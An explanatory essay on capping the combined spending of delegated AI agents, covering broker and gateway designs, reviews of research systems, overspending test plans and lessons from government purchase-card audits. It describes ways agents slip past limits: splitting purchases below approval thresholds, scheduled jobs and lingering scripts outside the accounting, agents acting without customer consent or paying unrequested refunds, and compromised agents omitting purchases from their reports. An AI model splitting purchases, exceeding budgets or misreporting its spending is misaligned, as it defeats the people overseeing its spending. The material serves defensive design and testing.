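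*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests macaroon-style tokens with a broker, a program that every tool call must pass through. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack in the test, including a stolen token and a compromised subagent. It checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, who is presenting it and whether the call meets the caveats. These checks don't include a running total, but a builder could add one to the broker, since it already handles every call.

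### What current systems prove and test

In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) compared eight widely used toolkits for building agents. All eight could cap the number of steps and the running time, but none had a conservation rule for delegation. Several research systems now have one, though the amount of evidence for them varies widely.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that divides budgets of model tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's balance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so a main agent with $2,000 could give a subagent −$500 and end up with $2,500. The two balances still added up to $2,000, so checking their sum would not have caught the fault. The conservation rule therefore has to forbid negative amounts. Version 0.0.3 also let agents continue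 after their dollar budget ran out. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in version 0.0.4.

Sikaroudi's experiment tested a different feature, which makes an agent get a customer's "yes" before it changes a flight booking. With GPT-4.1 and customers who pushed back, an ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, and the Concordat agent never did. This is good evidence that software can enforce the order of an agent's steps, but not that budgets hold when agents divide them.

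*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) treats agents as an operating system treats programs, and charges each action to the agent that performs it and to all of that agent's ancestors. Its reservations survive a crash. The software releases a reservation if the action certainly never started, and charges the full reserved amount if it's unclear whether the action started and no better measurement is available. It also counts model calls and tokens, but Zhang warns that these counts don't match what the provider bills.

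In scripted tests, Agent libOS passed all 33 safety tasks, and none of the 119 actions was unauthorised. It also recovered correctly from crashes at six points in an operation. This matters for budgets because a reservation is useful only if the software can determine after a restart what happened to the action. But no reported result separately tests whether several children can together exceed their parent's budget, so the ancestor accounting is described but not directly tested.

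**Agent Contracts.** Ye and Tan give each agent a contract that sets out its task, deadline and budgets, such as 100,000 tokens and $5 of outside costs. The budgets of an agent's children can't add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan report no violations of this rule in an experiment that Zhu and Wang describe as 50 topics handled by three agents. The experiment shows the rule working in normal operation, but it didn't include the lost replies and late payments that cause trouble when money returns to a parent. The software checks budgets between actions, so a single expensive model call can exceed a budget before anyone knows its cost.

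**Code-Agent.** *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim. Its system examines a codebase to decide how many agents a programming task needs. Each agent has six limits, including tool calls, tokens and seconds. Before the first model call, the software checks that the planned budgets fit together. If they do, according to the paper's theorem, the agents' combined use will never exceed the main agent's budget, however often they retry.

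The proof is essentially the argument at the start of this section, applied to all six limits. It works only if each parent's own use counts along with its children's budgets. Talluri and colleagues include the parent's use in the full proof but leave it out of a worked example. In that example, the main agent has 100 tool calls and divides all 100 among three subagents, so one call of its own could bring the total to 101.

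The proof also holds only if each agent stays within its own budget. Talluri and colleagues treat this as a property of their software, which they say checks before each operation. But their published algorithm checks only whether a limit has already been reached. If not, it runs every tool call the model outputs and records the calls afterwards. An agent that has used 49 of its 50 calls can therefore make five more and finish with 54. The theorem is sound if its conditions hold, but this algorithm doesn't guarantee that each agent stays within its budget. Reserving calls against the budget before running them would guarantee it.

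The theorem also assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. If that amount varies, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that average use stays within the budget, so a single run can exceed it. Their experiments did little to test the limits. All five multi-step jobs finished, using about 6,000 tokens each on average, and even the smallest standard budget gives one agent 10,000.

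Zhu and Wang have the best evidence on crashes and lost messages. They prove that their design keeps the family within its limit if the gateway behaves as specified and agents cannot bypass it. They also searched a small model of the design for errors and crashed two running programs on purpose. These checks caught a deliberately faulty version that returned money after a timeout. They did not test the design in production.

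### Work outside the family tree

All these designs depend on software that knows which agent started which. Some work leaves that family tree.

| Work | What the family's totals miss |
|---|---|
| A job that a subagent schedules to reorder printer ink every night | The orders, which begin after the subagent has finished and returned its share |
| A script that keeps running after its session ends | Everything the script does from then on |
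| An outside agent that a subagent hires through an API | Whatever the outside agent and its own subagents do |

If the nightly ink order costs $90, the company spends $2,700 in 30 days, and no agent's total includes any of it. Zhang acknowledges this kind of gap in Agent libOS, which can't observe the effects of programs that bypass it. Zhu and Wang exclude it by assumption, since their proof covers only actions that pass through the gateway.

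The remedy is to count each action at the resource it uses. For purchases, the company can use the payment service described earlier, which holds its card details and wallet keys. That service adds a $90 purchase to the company's total whether the request comes from a subagent, a script or a hired agent. The database can count deletions, and the company's mail server can count emails. Like a gateway, this fails if a script has its own copy of the card number.

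The resource has less information about who is making a request than the family tree does. Each request can carry a signed label naming its task, so that the payment service can enforce the narrower limits by counting the payment against that task and its ancestors as well as the company. Requests from old scripts and forgotten jobs will often have no valid label. The service can refuse them, or count them against the company's total and also limit all unlabelled requests to a small combined amount, such as $100 a day.

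A scheduled job also needs money that stays available after the agent that created it has finished. If a subagent has $400 for a task and sets up ten weekly orders of $30, the software should move $300 to an account for the job, with an end date, and leave the subagent $100. Any money left in the job's account can return to the main agent after the last order settles.

Before an outside agent starts work, the company can reserve the highest fee it might owe. Anything the agent buys on the company's account passes through the payment service and counts as usual. But if the agent emails the company's customers from its own servers, the company's mail server doesn't count those messages. A contract can set a maximum number of messages, but the company can't enforce it in software. The company can limit the harm by giving the agent only the addresses it needs. If the agent receives 50 addresses,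 it can't email the other 1,950 customers, though it can still email those 50 any number of times.

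## Testing a total limit and detecting what it misses

A company can find many faults in a cumulative limit by trying to overspend in a test environment. The tester tries to spend the same total through every route that could split it and records how much gets through. Some purchases are never counted toward the limit, such as those on a card the company forgot to connect. To find those, the company has to search its records for purchases that look like parts of a larger one.

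### A test for the running example

Suppose the company limits its agents to a combined $2,000 in any 24 hours, with the usual cap of $500 per purchase. The tester replaces the real sellers with a test seller, a program that accepts every order and keeps its own list of them. In each test the agents try to spend $6,000, and the result is the largest total on this list in any 24 hours.

| Route | What the agents attempt | Correct result | Result that shows a fault |
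|---|---|---|---|
| One action | One order for $6,000 | $0 | $6,000: the software enforces neither limit |
| Many small actions | 15 orders of $400 from one subagent | $2,000 | $6,000: the software checks each order alone and keeps no total |
| Window boundary | Eight $400 orders just before midnight and seven just after | $2,000 | $4,000: the total resets at midnight |
| Parallel sessions | Five $400 orders from each of three sessions at once | $2,000 | Over $2,000: each session has its own total, or the software has a race |
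| Subagents | Three $500 orders from each of four subagents | $2,000 | $6,000: each subagent received a copy of the limit |
| Restart | $2,000 of orders, a restart, $2,000 more, another restart and $2,000 more | $2,000 | $6,000: the total disappears when the software stops |

A tester can't use the company's own running total to judge whether the limit held, because a lost update can leave that total too low. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a security test for financial agents, with six scenarios on compliance and money laundering. It likewise judged attacks by changes in a business database and not by the agent's text alone.

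If the parallel test lets too much through, the tester should repeat it with the sessions running one after another. If $6,000 still gets through, each session has its own total. If the excess disappears, the fault is a race condition. The same comparison works for subagents.

A race is easy to miss when plenty of the limit remains. The tester should bring the total to $1,600, make the test seller wait 30 seconds before it confirms an order, and have all four subagents request a $400 chair at the same moment. Only one request should succeed. The test also needs many repetitions, because a fault that appears in 5 per cent of runs has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs and a 95 per cent chance in 60 runs.

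In a harder version of the restart test, the tester stops the software with $1,600 spent, after the test seller has accepted a fifth $400 order but before the confirmation arrives. If the agents can buy another chair after the restart, the total reaches $2,400, and the software has failed to count the order that was still open.

One limit can hide a fault in another. Suppose the software rounds each charge to the nearest dollar, so a 40-cent purchase adds nothing to the total. At 120 orders an hour, the four subagents can spend only $1,152 on such items in 24 hours, so the fault never shows. It would show as soon as someone raised the rate limit, so the tester should switch off the rate limit and place 5,001 of these orders, which cost $2,000.40. For the same reason, the company should repeat the tests whenever it adds agents or payment providers. In Mohammadi's simulation, checks that were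 enough for ten agents failed with fifty.

The tester should also combine routes that pass separately, and confirm that ordinary work still gets through, since a limit that refused every order would also prevent overspending. For example, the subagent buying thirty $40 items for thirty desks should be able to buy all of them. Yang and colleagues included 107 legitimate requests alongside their 856 attacks to measure how often defences raise false alarms.

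### Bunching just below a threshold

Even a limit that passes these tests adds up only purchases that share its key, period and unit. An agent could buy one part of a server through the company's account and have an employee claim another as an expense, or it could buy one part a week. It could also sign up for a free trial that later becomes a paid contract, which adds nothing to a dollar total on the day it signs up.

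Such splits may show up in the purchase amounts. Suppose the agents made about 20 purchases a month in each $20 price band between $440 and $560 before the company introduced its $500 cap. After the cap, they make 50 a month between $480 and $500. The extra 30 are called bunching, and they suggest the cap changed what the agents buy. But the count alone doesn't show which 30 of the 50 purchases changed or how. An agent may have split a larger order, chosen a cheaper model or, like the agents that paid unrequested $500 refunds, spent the maximum allowed.

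The comparison with earlier purchases matters because prices cluster for innocent reasons, such as sellers' habit of charging $499. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) used this kind of comparison on public contracts, after a reform let public bodies choose in advance which firms could compete for contracts below certain new thresholds. An earlier version, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, explains that comparing contract values before and after the reform separates the effect of the thresholds from features of the distribution that don't change over time. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the thresholds in construction and services, and less so in goods.

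Tas (2019) used European Union procurement data to look for individual public authorities that bunch contracts just below a threshold. The method tests whether the number of contracts jumps at the threshold by more than chance would explain. Between 10 and 13 per cent of the authorities examined had a high probability of bunching. Contracts below the threshold cost 18 to 28 per cent more on average when the authority had an elevated probability of bunching. This is evidence that avoiding a threshold can cost money, though authorities that bunch may also pay more for other reasons.

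Both studies concern contract values, which officials can lower without splitting anything, so the studies show that people respond to thresholds but not how often they split purchases. A check for bunching can also miss a split. If an agent buys a $1,200 server as three $400 parts, each purchase is well below the $500 limit.

### Similarity of time, target and purpose

Related purchases often have similar timing, payees and purposes. The US government has long looked for such purchases on its employees' payment cards. A cardholder can buy goods up to a set amount, the micropurchase threshold, without seeking competing quotations, but federal purchasing rules forbid splitting a larger purchase to stay below it.

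*Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), lists four patterns from the department's guidance. Each has a close equivalent among AI agents.

| Pattern in VA guidance | Equivalent for the $1,200 server |
|---|---|
| One cardholder, one vendor, same day | A subagent orders three parts from one seller |
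| One cardholder, similar items, several vendors, same day | A subagent orders a part from each of three sellers |
| One cardholder, similar items, over a period | A subagent orders a part each week |
| Several cardholders with the same approving official, similar items, close together in time | Three subagents of one main agent order a part each |

Under the guidance, a pattern of purchases counts as splitting only if together they exceed the single purchase limit and the cardholder knew the total requirement when making the first one. An agent system can often check the second condition more easily than an auditor can, because its log may contain the original request and the agent's plan. If the plan listed all three parts before the agent bought any, the total was known from the start.

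Knowing how much was needed also helps distinguish a split order from one repeated by mistake. FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, reports that a VA cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900 and, 22 minutes later, 16 more from the same vendor at the same price. If an agent's log showed those two orders, the agent might have split an order for 32 cables, or it might have repeated an order for 16 after losing the confirmation. A reviewer could tell which by checking how many cables were requested.

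*CIGIE Purchase Card Initiative*, a 2018 audit by the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general, tested these signs against paperwork. Cardholders had made more than 420,000 purchases in six months. Software scored them for several kinds of risk, including possible splits, weekend purchases and questionable vendors. The auditors classed 20,133 as high-risk and examined a random sample of 100. Eight included potential splits, and the auditors concluded that four broke the rules.

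One of the four was part of a set of six copier maintenance agreements bought from one vendor on one day for a total of $6,960. The agency argued that the purchases were separate because they were for different offices, came out of different accounts and began with requests from different officials. But the same official had signed all six requests. In another case, the agency said nobody knew it would need antenna mounts until after it had paid for the installation. But the invoice listed the mounts and the installation as tasks 2.2 and 2.3, which pointed to a single project.

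The auditors needed these documents because the amounts and dates fit both explanations. We can't estimate from their sample how common splitting was among all purchases, because it included only those the software had scored as high-risk.

### How many alarms are right

Most tasks involve no split, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks and split purchases in 10 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the splits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other tasks would flag 9 real splits and about 100 tasks with no split.

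- It flags 9 of the 10 split tasks.
- It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 100.
- Of about 109 alarms, 9 are right, which is about 8 per cent.

In general, if p is the share of tasks with a split, d the share of splits the detector catches and f the share of honest tasks it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Catching every split would raise the share of flags that are correct only to about 9 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 47 per cent, so a builder should usually reduce false alarms first.

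The answer also depends heavily on how common splits are, and official figures vary. USDA OIG's *Government Purchase Card* (2023) sampled 200 of 428,645 purchases worth between $100 and $10,000 each, and found that four belonged to split-purchase patterns. That is 2 per cent, but if the auditors drew a simple random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. At the Internal Revenue Service, TIGTA (2026) reports five confirmed instances among 9,478 purchases in six months of 2025, or roughly 5 per 10,000. This counts only splits that the agency found and confirmed, so it may be too low. The table applies both rates to a detector that catches 90 per cent of splits.

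| Splits per 10,000 | Alarms that are right if f is 1 per cent | Alarms that are right if f is 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 10 | 8 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 200 | 65 per cent | 95 per cent |

A detector's published accuracy can mislead for the same reason. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) describes a money-laundering detector that caught 97 per cent of the laundering in its tests, with 84 per cent of its alarms correct. The test transactions came from an artificial dataset in which about 0.16 per cent of transactions were laundering. The paper also cites a rate of one in 21,000 transactions at some banks. If the test data had the same share of laundering as the whole dataset, and the detector made errors at the same rates at such a bank, only about 13.5 per cent of its alarms there would be correct.

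Simple rules can produce many alarms. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) flagged a potential split whenever one cardholder's purchases on one card in one day totaled more than $10,000. The rule produced 12,144 potential splits in a year, or 33 a day, and the review did not check them individually. The rule would flag a cardholder who bought $6,000 of bandages and $5,000 of chairs on the same day, but might miss one who spread the bandages over two days.

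An auditor may also find nothing wrong with the flagged cases. *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed selected small purchases in high-risk categories and found no improper ones.

### What an alarm justifies

When 8 per cent of alarms are correct, suspending an agent after each one would interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks to stop nine splits. Accusing the employee behind the task would be worse, as the IRS's wrongful structuring seizures showed on a larger scale. Each alarm does justify checking the purchase request. At five minutes per check, reviewing all 109 alarms would take about nine hours.

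The software can do part of the review by comparing each flagged purchase with the original request. Suppose this check clears 90 per cent of the false alarms and mistakenly clears 10 per cent of the true ones. About 10 false alarms and eight true ones remain, so almost half of the remaining alarms are true. At that level, the company can reasonably hold the next related purchase until someone has looked at it. The agent's other tasks can continue, and the cumulative limit still applies to all of them.

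Even a confirmed split doesn't prove bad intent. In St. Louis, VA OIG found that 12 cardholders had made 178 split purchases from one vendor in two years, worth about $425,000. One cardholder made six purchases, totalling almost $15,000, for fire protection work in six rooms of one building. Staff believed that work in a different room or building counted as a separate purchase, and the former head of engineering said they had learned this in a training session years earlier. The inspectors found that managers had not asked for the splits.

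An agent with the same mistaken rule in its instructions would split every job by room. Suspending the agent wouldn't help if its replacement received the same instructions. The company has to correct the rule and then check which earlier purchases followed the mistaken one.

A company should respond more firmly when it has stronger evidence that someone meant to avoid approval. If an employee's instructions tell an agent to keep each payment below $500 so that nobody has to approve it, the company has direct evidence of that intent and can revoke the agent's access to payments while it investigates. Purchases at or just below the threshold are weaker evidence. A VA OIG fraud alert (2025) lists them as a warning sign when they are routine.

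### Approval with the total in view

Some alarms and many large purchases go to a person who must approve or refuse them. A request for "a $400 computer part" is easy to approve, and so are three in one afternoon when each is considered separately. The same official signed all six copier requests, but each form described only its own agreement.

The approver needs to see the purchase as part of a whole. For the second server part, the screen could show:

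- **The plan:** part 2 of 3 for a $1,200 server, which an employee requested that morning.
- **This task so far:** $400 spent, $400 requested now and $400 still to come.
- **The company's total:** $1,400 of $2,000 spent in the past 24 hours, or $1,800 if the approver agrees.
- **Similar purchases:** one other computer part from the same seller this week.

The approver would notice that the third part would take the total to $2,200, which is over the limit, so the company might end up with only two of the server's three parts. Showing the approver this plan before the agent buys anything would be better. The approver can then cover all $1,200, for named parts and sellers, in one decision and is interrupted once instead of three times. The agent needs a new approval only if the plan changes.

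The software should calculate the totals from its own records, because an agent's summary can leave out a purchase by another subagent, and an agent under an attacker's control could leave one out deliberately. The plan is harder to verify because it describes purchases that haven't happened yet, but the software can compare it with the employee's original request and refuse any later purchase that doesn't fit the approved plan.

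A busy approver is unlikely to remember the earlier parts of a split request. VA limits most approving officials to 25 card accounts each, or 40 for accounts that buy prosthetics. VA OIG found 26 officials over the ordinary limit and 14 over the prosthetics limit. The first group's accounts had about 240,800 purchases in a year, or 37 per official per working day, assuming 250 working days. The prosthetics group's accounts had about 326,400, or 93 per official per working day. Agents can produce requests much faster than people, so the number of requests per approver needs its own limit.

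### Harm that appears only in combination

Some combinations of actions do harm that no running total can measure. Suppose only two employees know how to run a company's payroll, and an agent approves leave for both for the week of payday. Either approval would be harmless alone. The total number of leave days is normal and neither employee has exceeded their allowance, but the company can't pay its staff on time.

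If each approval is charged zero because it does no harm alone, the total is also zero. Raising the charges enough to block this pair would also block many harmless pairs, such as leave for one payroll employee and one driver. The harm depends on how the two approvals interact, which their total doesn't measure.

A builder can write a rule for a combination that someone has foreseen, such as requiring at least one payroll employee to be at work at all times. Such rules can't cover every combination, because an agent with 1,000 kinds of action has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three, nearly all of them harmless.

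For the rest, a person or another model that can see every step has to judge the plan as a whole. A reviewer who reads "approve leave for both payroll staff in the last week of the month" has a good chance of seeing the problem, but is very unlikely to see it if the two requests arrive in different sessions on different days. The software can help by grouping requests that affect the same team, system or date, although whoever sets up the grouping needs some idea of what might go wrong.

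The parts may also go to agents that work for different companies. Each company can then review its own agent's entire plan and find nothing harmful, because no single company's records contain all the parts. Pooling the records would expose customers' private business to many outsiders, and a detector that searched them would face the same base-rate problem with far more combinations to examine. Lowering each company's limit wouldn't prevent this either, since two individually harmless actions may be enough to cause the harm.
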